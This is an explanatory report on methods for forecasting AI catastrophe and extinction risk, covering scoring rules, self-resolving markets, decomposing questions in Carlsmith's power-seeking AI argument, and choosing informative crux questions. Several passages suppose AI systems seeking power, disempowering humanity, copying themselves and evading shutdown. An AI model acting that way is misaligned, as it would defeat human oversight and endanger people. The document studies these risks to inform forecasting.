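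On the main measure, which used each person's middle estimate, reciprocal scoring did as well as the Brier score. The median forecaster's error was 0.52 standard deviations below the control group's average in one paid group and 0.53 below in the other, compared with 0.34 below for the control group's median forecaster. When Karger and colleagues counted the whole range of each forecast, the Brier group did somewhat better than the reciprocal group (0.61 against 0.51), a statistically significant difference. Both paid groups beat the control group on both measures. This supports the institute's argument for asking questions it can score, though the gain over unscored answers was modest.

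The experiment didn't test the situation that matters for extinction, in which nobody's reward depends on the facts. The 17 superforecasters were competing to predict real outcomes accurately, and participants could expect the superforecasters to know more than they did themselves. As Lehmann says, people have a clearer reason to be honest when they are guessing what better forecasters think than when they are guessing what their equals think.

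In a second study, two teams of experienced forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how 13 policies would affect American COVID-19 deaths. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for 2020. In August 2020, their combined median forecast was 280,000 deaths for that year and 110,212 for 2021. The actual tolls were almost 379,000 in 2020 and almost 317,000 in the first nine months of 2021. So two teams can agree closely and both be far off. Of the 19 people who completed a survey afterwards, seven said they had sometimes reported estimates that differed from their exact beliefs, by about 15% on average.

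The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, used reciprocal scoring to reward long-run forecasts, including forecasts of extinction. Its 169 participants included superforecasters and specialists in the risks concerned, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. As the blog Astral Codex Ten explains in *The Extinction Tournament*, most of the prize money went to things other than predicting extinction, such as making persuasive arguments and predicting intermediate steps like a small pandemic or a limited nuclear exchange.

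Extinction meant a world population below 5,000, so someone might survive to confirm it. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause this by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. For a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years, the figures were 2.13% and 12%. The participants had months to argue and a reason to predict one another's forecasts, but the two groups' medians still differed several-fold, so it seems doubtful that careful forecasters will reach the same answer about AI. The participants most worried about AI also overestimated how worried the others were, so rewarding people for predicting others' forecasts wouldn't necessarily pull extreme forecasts towards the middle.

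Checking short-term accuracy hasn't settled the argument. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the two groups were about equally accurate on them. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports no correlation between people's short-run accuracy and their beliefs about existential risk. A policymaker therefore can't simply adopt the long-run forecasts of whoever did best on the early questions.

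The method is still useful for showing who disagrees with whom. In their 2022 paper on existential risk, Karger and colleagues recommend pairing every distant question with a reciprocal one, so that teams learn within days how well they understand the other side. They expect, but have not shown, that forecasts of other people's forecasts lose accuracy more slowly over time than forecasts of events. They also warn that agreement between teams may only reflect a shared misconception.

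### Markets that settle themselves

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, replace the other group with the last person to trade. It works like this:

1. Traders arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts, adds whatever he or she privately knows, and enters a new probability.
2. After every forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last.
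3. When it closes, the last forecast stands in for the truth. The last few traders get a flat fee, and the payment to everyone else depends on how much they improved on the forecast just before theirs.

The payment is based on the log score. If a trader raises the forecast from 20% to 30% and the last forecast is 40%, the payment is 0.4 × ln(30/20) + 0.6 × ln(70/80), or about 0.08 units. If the last forecast is 20% instead, the trader loses about 0.03 units. An organiser who wants an average of 50 traders to be paid this way, followed by ten on the flat fee, would set the chance of closing at 1 in 60.

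If a trader is honest and later traders believe the trader's forecast, the trader's best prediction of the last forecast is their own current belief. Later information may move the forecast up or down, but a trader who could predict the direction would already have adjusted their own forecast.

The flat fee removes an incentive to exaggerate. Matching forecasts score better when they are confident (−0.20 for two forecasts of 95%, −0.67 for two of 60%), so a trader just before the end might otherwise exaggerate to pull the last trader's forecast in the same direction. If enough people with new information trade in between, what they know outweighs the exaggeration, and Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is then an equilibrium. There are other equilibria, including one in which everyone repeats the same number, but that one pays nothing because nobody improves on anyone else's forecast.

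The proof assumes that traders start with the same beliefs and that each has some private information, independent of the others' given the outcome. But most people forecasting AGI or extinction have read the same public evidence. If later traders add little, the last forecast mostly repeats the early ones, and a shared mistake is rewarded as if it were true. The last trader also has a lot of power. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) raises this point and adds that the design relies on traders who don't care about the outcome. Someone who wants AI regulation might accept a small loss to push up a published extinction probability.

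Srinivasan and colleagues left experiments to later work. Lehmann describes two earlier tests of simpler self-resolving markets, which paid out at their own prices. In one, by Ahlstrom-Vij (2020), people estimated the share of black balls in an urn, and the self-resolving market was as accurate as an ordinary one. But few participants passed a test of whether they understood the rules, so they may have traded as if the true answer would be revealed. The other, by Slamka and colleagues (2012), had 78 participants. Its self-resolving markets did slightly worse than the ordinary one and no better than chance on yes/no questions.

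We can learn little from either experiment about a forecast for 2100. After reviewing more than 25 ways of rewarding answers nobody can check, Lehmann doesn't yet recommend any of them for use in policy or business, mainly because respondents rarely understand them. Exchanges haven't adopted them either. *SoK* (2025), a survey of markets that run on blockchains, attributes this to their complexity, the ease with which one person can open many accounts, and the risk that voters rely on a common source.

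Two newer proposals try to bring traders' reasons into the market. In *Collective intelligence in science* (2026), traders use play money and explain themselves in a chat. A random draw then decides who wins, so if the final price is 30%, "yes" has a 30% chance of winning. *Evidence Markets* (2026) describes a market that settles based on the evidence traders submit. That might suit a dispute over whether AI progress had been rapid, since people could submit test results and employment figures. It would help much less with questions about extinction, because the decisive evidence would arrive too late.

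### Counting deaths instead of taking votes

An organiser can sometimes avoid these problems by asking about a disaster that would leave people able to settle the question. The Forecasting Research Institute did this for several risks in the ninth LEAP survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the same definition used in the 2022 tournament. It asked separately for the chance of a catastrophe directly caused by AI and of one from any cause. It also asked about smaller events, with a threshold of at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event of this smaller size, the median superforecaster 70%, and the median member of the public 35%.

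With these thresholds, most of the question can be settled by counting, although someone still has to decide whether AI caused the deaths. A bank that fails after an AI system introduces an error might also have had careless managers. Deciding the cause is a narrower judgement than deciding whether progress was rapid, and a written rule about causes can narrow it further.

This survey used the slow and rapid scenarios again, this time as assumptions for other forecasts. Assuming slow progress by 2030, the median expert gave an AI catastrophe a 0.08% chance by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. Assuming rapid progress, the figures were 1%, 5% and 10%. Experts no longer had to guess how a panel would vote, so these answers should be closer to what they believe. Disagreement over the scenarios remains a problem, though, because anyone scoring the forecasts will first have to decide which scenario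 happened.

The survey also included an outcome that governments would announce themselves. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute ruled that this didn't count, because Anthropic had already released the models. The rule settled the question clearly, but an official who wanted to know when governments would start to limit access to dangerous models would have counted the suspension.

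## Splitting a large question into smaller ones

The ninth LEAP survey asked each expert for a single probability of an AI catastrophe. That number doesn't show how the expert arrived at it, or why another expert's number is ten times higher. A question writer can instead split the outcome into parts, collect a forecast for each part and combine them, which forecasters call decomposition. This can make a hard judgement easier and show where two people disagree. It can also change the final forecast several-fold, even when nobody has learned anything new about AI.

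### Steps, routes and factors

The right arithmetic depends on how the parts fit together.

| What the parts are | Example | How to combine them | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps that must all happen | A company builds a dangerous model, releases it, and the model causes a disaster | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) | Judging later steps as if the earlier ones were still in doubt |
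| Alternative routes | A disaster happens through an accident or an attack | P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) | Counting overlaps twice, or forgetting a route |
| Factors of a quantity | Share of work hours that AI assists = share of hours worked by AI users × share of those hours in which they use it | X × Y | Treating the factors as unrelated |

The probabilities of different routes to an outcome can be added only if no two routes can both happen. Otherwise, the sum counts the overlap more than once. Suppose a forecaster gives three routes to a disaster 50%, 40% and 30%. The sum is 120%, which is impossible. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 79%. If they tend to happen together, it is lower, and could be as low as 50%. Overlaps matter much less when the probabilities are small. Routes of 5%, 4% and 3% add up to 12%, compared with 11.5%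 if they are independent.

A long list of routes to an outcome can make an unlikely outcome look likely. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that slight overestimates of each route's probability add up to a large overestimate of the total. Ten separate routes at 5% each come to 50%, but if the right figure for each is 2%, the total should be 20%. People rarely write down the sum. More often they say that something could happen in many ways, and the listener imagines a high total.

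A question writer can split a question on whether some other event happens, which gives routes to the outcome that never overlap and leave nothing out. The probability of the outcome is then P(event) × P(outcome given the event) + P(no event) × P(outcome given no event). *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization* (Molly, 2025) describes an expert who first puts an outcome at 10% and gets 13% after splitting the question this way. For example, an event with a 25% chance would give that figure if the outcome had a 40% chance with it and a 4% chance without it, since 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.13. The expert has learned no new facts, so the two answers can't both be right. Molly, who works at Metaculus, treats such a mismatch as a sign that the event matters to the forecast.

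Multiplying separate forecasts can give the wrong answer when the same cause drives several factors. Suppose two futures are equally likely. In one, AI proves very useful, 80% of working hours belong to people who use it, and they use it for 40% of those hours, so AI assists 32% of all hours. In the other, the figures are 40% and 10%, so AI assists 4%. The average share of hours assisted is 18%. Forecasting each factor separately would give averages of 60% and 25%, which multiply to 15%. Errors also multiply, so a forecaster who estimates each of three factors at twice its true value gets a result eight times too high.

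### Why each step must assume the earlier ones

Small differences in the probability of each step compound along a chain. If each of six steps has an 80% chance, given that the earlier ones happen, the chance of all six is 0.8⁶, or 26%. If each has a 90% chance, it is 53%. Few forecasters could say with confidence whether a step in the future of AI is 80% or 90% likely, yet using 90% instead of 80% for all six steps roughly doubles the final estimate.

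It is just as important to estimate the chance of each step given the ones before it. Suppose the world is equally likely to handle AI badly or well. If it handles AI badly, each of six steps towards a disaster independently has a 95% chance. If it handles AI well, each has a 65% chance. The chance of any one step considered alone is the average, 80%, and multiplying six of these gives 26%. But the true chance of all six is the average of 0.95⁶ and 0.65⁶, which is 41%. Each step that happens is evidence that the world is handling AI badly, which makes the next step more likely. The right answers for the six steps in order are 80%, 83%, 85%, 88%, 90% and 91%. Anyone who multiplied the answers to six separate questions on a platform would therefore get too low a figure, even if every forecast were correct.

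Multiplying the chances of separate steps can also give too high a probability. Suppose a serious AI accident and a decade without new AI laws each have a 50% chance. Multiplying gives a 25% chance of both. But if an accident would make governments act, the chance of no new laws given an accident might be only 20%, and the right answer is 10%. A survey about steps therefore has to tell respondents which steps to assume. Respondents then have the harder task of imagining that world properly.

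### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known chain in AI forecasting comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) by Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. The paper concerns AI systems that make plans, understand how gaining power would help those plans, and outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as hacking or scientific research. It splits the chance that such systems cause an existential catastrophe (a disaster that ruins humanity's long-term future) by 2070 into six premises, each of which assumes that the earlier ones are true.

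The forecasting company Good Judgment later put the same premises to superforecasters. They answered alone, then debated on a shared platform, and made their final updates in May 2023. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* reports the medians.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 80% |
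| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
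| *Product* | 5% | 0.2% |

If Good Judgment had asked only for the final probability, readers would have learned only that superforecasters were less worried than Carlsmith. Their answers on the individual premises show that they were more worried than he was about the first half of the argument. Their probabilities for the first three premises multiply to 42%, against Carlsmith's 21%, while those for the last three multiply to 0.5%, against his 25%. The disagreement is about whether a misbehaving AI would do great damage and whether people could then stop it, so an official would learn more from evidence on those points than from another argument about when powerful AI will arrive.

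Part of the gap between Carlsmith's estimate and the superforecasters' comes from the last premise, which asks how bad it would be for people to lose power permanently. Carlsmith regards this as largely a question of ethics rather than AI. If the superforecasters had given that premise Carlsmith's 95%, the product of their probabilities would be 0.5% instead of 0.2%.

When Good Judgment asked for the chance that all six premises were true, the superforecasters' median was 1%, five times the product of their medians for the separate premises. They may not have fully assumed that the earlier premises were true when judging the later ones, but taking medians before multiplying can also produce such a gap. Suppose three forecasters judge a chain of two premises. One says 60% and 10%, another 10% and 60%, and the last 10% for both. Their products are 6%, 6% and 1%, with a median of 6%. But the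 median for each premise is 10%, and multiplying those gives 1%. Researchers who use a chain should therefore multiply each person's answers before taking a median. They should also ask for the overall probability directly, as Good Judgment did.

Carlsmith attached little weight to the exact figures. Low and high guesses for the premises moved the result from about 1% to about 40%, and the central estimate ranged from 1% to 10% depending on Carlsmith's mood. Carlsmith also called the 5% estimate a lower bound, because even without strong incentives, somebody could release a dangerous system by accident or build one out of scientific curiosity. These routes added perhaps a percentage point or two. By May 2022, Carlsmith's estimate had risen above 10%.

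### The multiple-stage fallacy

Some critics think the method itself pushes such estimates down. Their standard example is from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave each a 50% chance, which made the nomination about 2% likely. After Trump passed the first four, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that he would pass the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

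Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* traces the fallacy to three mistakes. People multiply probabilities that don't assume the earlier stages happened, they overlook other ways to reach the outcome, and they prefer middling probabilities. Multiplying enough middling probabilities can make anything look unlikely, which gives a sceptic a reason to keep adding stages. The markets' 74% required probabilities such as 90% and 80% for the two remaining stages. Yudkowsky notes that people who have learned to fear overconfidence would hesitate to give such high numbers.

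The first mistake can account for much of Silver's error. Suppose Silver had allowed a 5% chance that Trump was much stronger than he looked, with a 90% chance of winning each stage, and had otherwise given him a 48% chance at each. Trump would still have had a 50% chance of winning the first stage. But after four wins, the chance that he was this strong would have risen from 5% to 39%, and his chance of winning the last two stages would have been 46% instead of 25%.

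The AI safety researcher Nate Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, applied the complaint to Carlsmith's six premises. Someone trying to sound reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will reach an overall probability near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares suspected that it mostly reflected the format.

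Two comparisons suggest that the format had a smaller effect than that. Carlsmith also wrote a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. The typical probability per premise fell from about 61% to 36% when there were fewer premises, so the answers didn't simply stay near the middle, but this is a weak check because Carlsmith tried to keep the versions consistent. Soares gave quick answers to both versions and got 77% with three premises and 69% with six. The longer chain lowered the estimate even for someone who knew about the fallacy, but only by eight points, so most of the gap between 5% and 77% is a real disagreement about AI.

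Soares's better argument is that the result depends on which outcome is broken into a series of conditions. Carlsmith made catastrophe depend on six things all going wrong. One could equally say that survival needs three things to go right: at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research community. At 50%, 75% and 60%, this gives survival a 22.5% chance, which is inconsistent with a 5% chance of catastrophe because the two must add up to 100%. Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive without all three, so 22.5% is only the chance that all three hold. Likewise, as Carlsmith had said, catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. How much each estimate misses depends on how likely the outcome is when a condition fails.

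In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Eli Lifland gave the six premises probabilities that multiply to 30%, but put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI in any way at 35–40%. The difference is Lifland's estimate of the risk that the premises miss. Lifland also thought the wording of the premises made people picture one dangerous system, when safety would require that no company or government ever releases one. The more organisations that can build such a system, the closer to 100% some of the answers should be.

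The programmer Jeff Kaufman, in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), defended multiplying the probabilities of successive steps. Yudkowsky had called Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics works, meaning that people frozen after death will one day be revived, an egregious case of the fallacy. Kaufman answered that each probability did assume the earlier steps had gone well, and that the only alternative route had a chance below 0.1%. He admitted that it is hard to imagine having seen a surprising event, and said this was a reason to trust such estimates less. But businesses routinely estimate how many visitors to a website will buy something by multiplying the share who pass each step, and Kaufman says this works much better than guessing the total. However, nobody can measure the steps towards an AI catastrophe the way a business can measure each step on thousands of visitors.

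The formula for a chain is a law of probability and gives the right answer whenever the inputs are right, so Yudkowsky goes too far in recommending that this style of reasoning never be used. Carlsmith's own remedy is more useful. If some underlying cause links the steps, a good argument should make that cause a premise. In the example of a world that handles AI well or badly, a survey could ask how likely each kind of world is and then ask for the chain of probabilities in each. The answers would combine to the correct 41%.

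### How the list of options changes the answer

Even people who make none of these mistakes may give an outcome a different probability depending on how it is divided. Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) proposes that people judge descriptions of events instead of the events themselves. "Death by accident" and "death by traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" mean the same thing, but people usually give the longer description a higher probability because it calls more examples to mind. They found that spelling out an outcome raises its judged probability and spelling out the alternatives lowers it. The effect was stronger when people judged probabilities than when they judged how often something happens.

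A survey that asks about "an AI catastrophe through a cyberattack, an engineered disease, a war, or any other cause" will probably get a higher number than one that asks about "an AI catastrophe". The longer wording may correct for causes that respondents would have forgotten, or it may lead them to overestimate very unlikely ones. The answers alone don't show which of these happened.

The number of options on a list also affects the probabilities people give. Fox and Clemen, in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, showed that these probabilities lean towards an equal share for every option. They suggest that people start from equal shares and then don't adjust enough. This effect is called *partition dependence*, because the answer depends on how the question writer divides up the possibilities. Clemen and Ulu's *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment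 of Continuous Variables* models the effect as a weighted average of a person's real opinion and an equal share.

Suppose people believe there is a 10% chance that a government project will build the first AGI, but their answers give 70% weight to that belief and 30% to an equal split among the listed options. If the options are "government project" and "anyone else", the equal share is 50%, and they answer 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 50% = 22%. If the list instead names nine other possible builders, the equal share is 10% and they answer 10%, so the longer list cuts the forecast by more than half.

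The evidence for the effect is good, but its size is uncertain. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* reports a preregistered replication of experiments by Fox and Rottenstreich. The results broadly supported partition dependence, but the effect varied more with context than the researchers had expected.

In *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field* (2013), Sonnemann, Camerer and colleagues found the bias even among traders with money at stake. It appeared in four kinds of market: a two-hour laboratory experiment, a field experiment on basketball and World Cup football that lasted several weeks, and existing markets on economic statistics and on horse races. A special explanation might account for any one of these results, but they argue that no rival explanation covers all four.

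The racing data came from 6.3 million starts between 1992 and 2001. According to Caltech's *Psychology Influences Markets*, bettors gave long shots better chances when fewer horses were running. An equal share is 17% in a field of six and 8% in a field of twelve, so bettors who lean towards equal shares raise a long shot's estimated chances most in a small field. If prices on AI behave the same way, the weakest company in a market on the best model would have a higher price if the exchange listed four companies than if it listed nine. Making the prices add up to 100% wouldn't remove this bias, since biased probabilities can add up to 100% too.

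The 2023 survey of AI researchers may show an effect of this kind. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers and published the results in 2024. The median date for a 50% chance was 2047 for every task and 2116 for every occupation, a gap of 69 years. The word "occupations" may make people think of judges, nurses and priests, and so of many ways in which full automation could fail. Support theory predicts that thinking of these would lower the probability people give to full automation. But respondents may also have understood the two questions differently, for example by counting the law or customers' preferences as part of an occupation.

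The dates are now outdated, because forecasters on Metaculus expect general AI much sooner, though under a different definition. The superforecasters who judged Carlsmith's premises gave AGI a 40% chance by 2070 but gave his powerful planning systems 80%. Carlsmith notes that the definitions differ, so both answers could be right, but he doubts that the difference justifies such a large gap.

A survey designer can measure such effects by randomly assigning each half of the respondents a different list or wording. If the halves give forecasts of 22% and 10%, the designer should publish both figures, because an average would hide how much the forecast depends on the list or wording.

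### Whether splitting makes forecasts more accurate

Good human forecasters do split questions. A participant in the Good Judgment Project, in a comment quoted beneath Yudkowsky's essay, recalled that the top forecasters multiplied the probabilities of stages "all the time". That project, which Kokotajlo (2019) reviews in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, was part of a tournament from 2011 to 2015 with hundreds of questions, mostly on geopolitical events more than a month away. The top forecasters' habit of splitting questions doesn't show that splitting made them the best, and it may work less well for a question about 2070.

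Bosse and colleagues tested splitting with AI forecasters on 500 questions drawn at random from the set that FutureSearch's system had written. For each question, a language model wrote three to five subquestions, which GPT-5 researched and forecast. Gemini 3 Pro then forecast the original question twice, once using ordinary research alone and once also using the subquestions, their forecasts and the research behind them. Adding this material improved the average Brier score from 0.141 to 0.132. The forecasts with subquestions did better in 94.4% of 10,000 resamples of the questions, so the gain is probably real but could be luck.

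The Brier score has one component for calibration and another for *refinement*, which is how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. With subquestions, calibration error fell from 0.026 to 0.008, but refinement, where higher is better, also fell, from 0.091 to 0.083. The subquestions therefore made the probabilities more realistic without making the model better at telling which events would happen. On the full set of questions, the models' average forecasts were between 37% and 42%, but only 29% of the questions settled "yes". The subquestions may mainly have reduced this lean towards "yes", and lowering every forecast might have achieved much of the same gain.

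The comparison also wasn't quite fair. The second forecast drew on slightly newer information, because the researchers collected material for the subquestions two days after the material for the original questions. It also drew on more research, and a fair test would have given the first forecast the same amount of extra research without splitting the question. The choice of model mattered more than the subquestions. With the same research, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.134 on the full set and GPT-5 scored 0.149.

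In this test, Gemini 3 Pro used the subforecasts as evidence for its own overall forecast instead of multiplying them, and every question resolved within about three months. The result is therefore weak support for long chains such as Carlsmith's. It better supports the more modest practice of answering a few informative subquestions first and then judging the large question as a whole.

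## Choosing the questions that would change a forecast

Answering a few informative subquestions can improve a forecast, but someone has to choose them, often from hundreds of candidates. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Philip Tetlock (2015) admitted that critics could compare forecasting tournaments, including his own Good Judgment Project, to a drunkard who looks for his keys under a street lamp because the light is better there. Researchers had mostly worked on the accuracy of forecasts because they knew how to measure it, but they did not know how to measure the quality of questions.

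### Clusters of early signs

Tetlock's remedy was to ask several smaller questions related to each important one. Nobody can score a forecast of whether China will become more aggressive, so an organiser can instead ask whether its navy will try to block American ships in part of the western Pacific, whether China will clash with Japan over disputed islands, and how much it will spend on defence. An audience member objected that a clash might only reflect a local quarrel. Tetlock agreed that such answers prove nothing, but thought that together they could shift a debate.

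He suggested the same approach for AI a year later, according to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Philip Tetlock, March 8, 2016* (2016). The foundation could list what it would expect to see soon if AI were advancing fast enough to disrupt the labour market, such as driverless Ubers by the end of 2017. He thought that knowing the field mattered a lot for writing such questions, and that good forecasters might not be especially good at writing them.

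To weigh an early sign, forecasters can judge how likely the sign is if the outcome is coming and how likely it is otherwise. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the *likelihood ratio*, and multiplying the odds of the outcome by that ratio gives the new odds. Suppose an outcome has a 10% chance, which is odds of 1 to 9, and three signs appear that are each twice as likely if the outcome is coming. Doubling the odds three times gives 8 to 9, or a 47% chance. Multiplying the ratios together is valid only if the signs are independent once the outcome is known. Treating three newspaper reports of the same event as separate signs would count one piece of evidence three times, which is why *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision making* recommends a varied set of signs.

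Likelihood ratios are a poor guide to choosing questions because they ignore how likely a sign is to appear. If an AI system seized control of a country's army, almost everyone would become more worried about extinction. But a question about whether this will happen by next year will almost certainly resolve "no", and hardly anyone will learn anything from that answer.

### How much an answer teaches on average

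*Value of information* (VOI) accounts for both how far an answer would move a forecast and how likely that answer is. The usual version measures uncertainty by *entropy*. For an event with probability x, entropy in bits is H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x). It is highest at 50%, where it equals 1 bit, and zero at 0% and 100%.

Let p be the current forecast of the ultimate question and q the chance that the crux settles "yes". The forecast would become p₁ after a "yes" and p₀ after a "no". VOI is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the crux settles:

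VOI = H(p) − qH(p₁) − (1 − q)H(p₀)

Suppose an official thinks an AI catastrophe by 2050 is 10% likely. The crux is whether outside testers will report by 2030 that a model can copy itself to other computers and evade shutdown. The official gives this a 20% chance, and would raise the catastrophe forecast to 30% after a "yes" and lower it to 5% after a "no". These numbers are consistent, since 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. The forecast's entropy is 0.469 bits at 10%, 0.881 at 30% and 0.286 at 5%, so the VOI is 0.469 − 0.2 × 0.881 − 0.8 × 0.286 = 0.064 bits, or about 14% of the official's initial uncertainty.

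A "yes" would leave the official more uncertain, because 30% is closer to 50% than 10% is. The official's expected uncertainty still falls, because "no" is the more likely answer and would lower the forecast below 10%. VOI can never be negative for someone whose probabilities are consistent with each other.

The table compares this crux with a much more dramatic event that has only a 1% chance of happening.

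| | Testers' report | Dramatic event |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of "yes" | 20% | 1% |
| Forecast after "yes" | 30% | 90% |
| Forecast after "no" | 5% | 9.2% |
| Likelihood ratio of "yes" | 3.9 | 81 |
| VOI | 0.064 bits | 0.026 bits |
| Share of current uncertainty | 14% | 6% |

The dramatic event's likelihood ratio is about 21 times the report's, but its VOI is less than half as high, because 99 times out of 100 the official would learn only that the risk is 9.2% rather than 10%.

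The last row of the table shows the percentage of maximum VOI, a measure used in *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024). It is a crux's VOI divided by the highest VOI any crux could have, which is H(p), the value of learning the answer to the ultimate question itself. Dividing by H(p) allows comparisons between people with very different starting probabilities. A forecaster who puts extinction at 0.1% has only 0.011 bits of uncertainty, so no question can have a higher VOI than that, but a question could still remove a quarter of the uncertainty.

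### Asking experts what would change their minds

McCaslin and colleagues used this measure to test whether interviews with experts produce better AI questions than forecasting platforms do. Their ultimate question was whether AI would cause human extinction, defined as a world population below 5,000, by 2100. Between May 2022 and October 2023, they held interviews of about an hour each with 21 experts on AI and existential risk and with three superforecasters.

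The interviewer first asked each expert for their probability of extinction. They then looked for events that could happen by about 2030, were at least 10% likely, and would raise that probability a lot. The expert chose the best one and estimated the chance of extinction if it happened. Repeating this for two later dates produced a path of increasingly worrying events, which the researchers call a conditional tree. The researchers offered $1,000 for an idea that led to one of the most valuable questions. Few of the experts had much experience writing forecasting questions, so a separate team turned their ideas into 75 questions with resolution criteria.

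Since 75 questions were too many to study closely, eight superforecasters gave each one a snap forecast in about a minute. On average, they gave AI extinction a 0.25% chance. Five people who knew the worried experts' views well also picked questions on the experts' behalf. In the main surveys, the superforecasters had about 20 minutes each for 13 of the interview questions and ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold. The researchers had chosen the platform questions mainly by how many people had answered them.

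Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all ten platform questions. Among questions that settle by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions (p = .025, so a gap this large would be unlikely if the two sets were equally good). Among those that settle between 2031 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but that gap could more easily be luck (p = .10). The table shows the five best interview questions and one of the two best platform questions.

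| Question | Average chance of "yes" | Average factor by which "yes" would multiply the extinction forecast | Percentage of maximum VOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI unintentionally kills more than a million people and the world's response doesn't reduce the risk | 6% | 23 | 6.3% |
| By 2030, AI systems shut many people out of their money, elections, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 16% | 13 | 3.6% |
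| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | 33% | 2.5 | 1.7% |
| By 2050, developers shut down an expensive AI system because it sought power | 38% | 2.4 | 1.6% |
| By 2030, experts think cheap extinction-level pathogens will be feasible | 39% | 1.9 | 1.4% |
| *Platform:* an AI passes a demanding Turing test by 2030 | 43% | 1.1 | 0.3% |

The Turing test question is almost ideal for a forecasting platform because it is clear, well known and has a probability near 50%, but the answer would hardly change anyone's forecast of extinction.

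The experts' questions also covered a different mix of subjects from those on existing platforms. McCaslin and colleagues sorted their questions and 265 platform questions by topic. Alignment (whether AI systems do what their developers intend) made up 20% of the interview set and 12% of the platform set, and harms caused by AI made up 20% and 7%. Platforms had a larger share of questions on AI's capabilities and the money invested in it (48% against 36%) and on social, political and economic matters (33% against 24%). One of the researchers compared 31 of the experts' ideas about alignment with the platform questions and judged that the platforms already mostly or completely covered only two.

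### What lies behind the ninefold advantage

The highest scores depend on a few people's answers. One superforecaster gave only a 0.5% chance of a "yes" to the question about people being shut out of money and elections, but a "yes" would have raised their extinction forecast from 0.1% to 10%. The question scored 25% of the maximum for this person, while the other seven would on average not have changed their forecasts. Without it, the remaining interview questions for 2030 would still be about seven times as informative as the platform questions, based on the published averages. Leaving out the question about a million deaths would cut the later interview questions' advantage from elevenfold to less than fivefold. No difference between any two questions was statistically significant, so their order in the table isn't reliable.

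A bigger problem for the comparison is that the superforecasters who did the one-minute screening also gave the final scores. Most of the interview questions in the final survey were chosen because those superforecasters, or the people standing in for the experts, had already rated them highly. As a check, two others were picked at random from the bottom half of the list. They scored 0.02% and 0.26%, within the platform questions' range of zero to 0.28%. Two questions are too few to be sure, but their scores suggest that much of the advantage came from screening. A fairer test would give 75 platform questions the same one-minute screening and compare the top-rated questions from each source.

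The scores also reflect what people expect to think once a crux is settled. Many survey respondents first gave inconsistent answers, which implied that extinction together with the crux was more likely than extinction alone, and the researchers had to ask them to revise. Nobody knows whether forecasters will change their forecasts as much as they said they would, because the first cruxes won't be settled until 2030.

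The one piece of evidence about real changes of mind is small and discouraging. When McCaslin and colleagues returned to seven of the superforecasters between February and May 2024, two had roughly quadrupled their extinction forecasts since the previous July, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. No question on the list had resolved in that time. The cause may have been other AI news, or just thinking about the scenarios. A "yes" to most of the questions in the table would have moved the average superforecaster less than these two moved.

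Eleven experts, most of whom put the chance of extinction at 5% or more, also scored some of the questions, though each question got only four to six answers. The question they scored highest was whether the world will still lack an aligned AGI in 2070, which was worth 14.7% of the maximum to them and 0.4% to the superforecasters. A "yes" could widen the gap between the groups, because it would make the experts more worried and the superforecasters, on average, slightly less worried. The superforecasters probably took the lack of an *aligned* AGI to mean that there would be no AGI at all.

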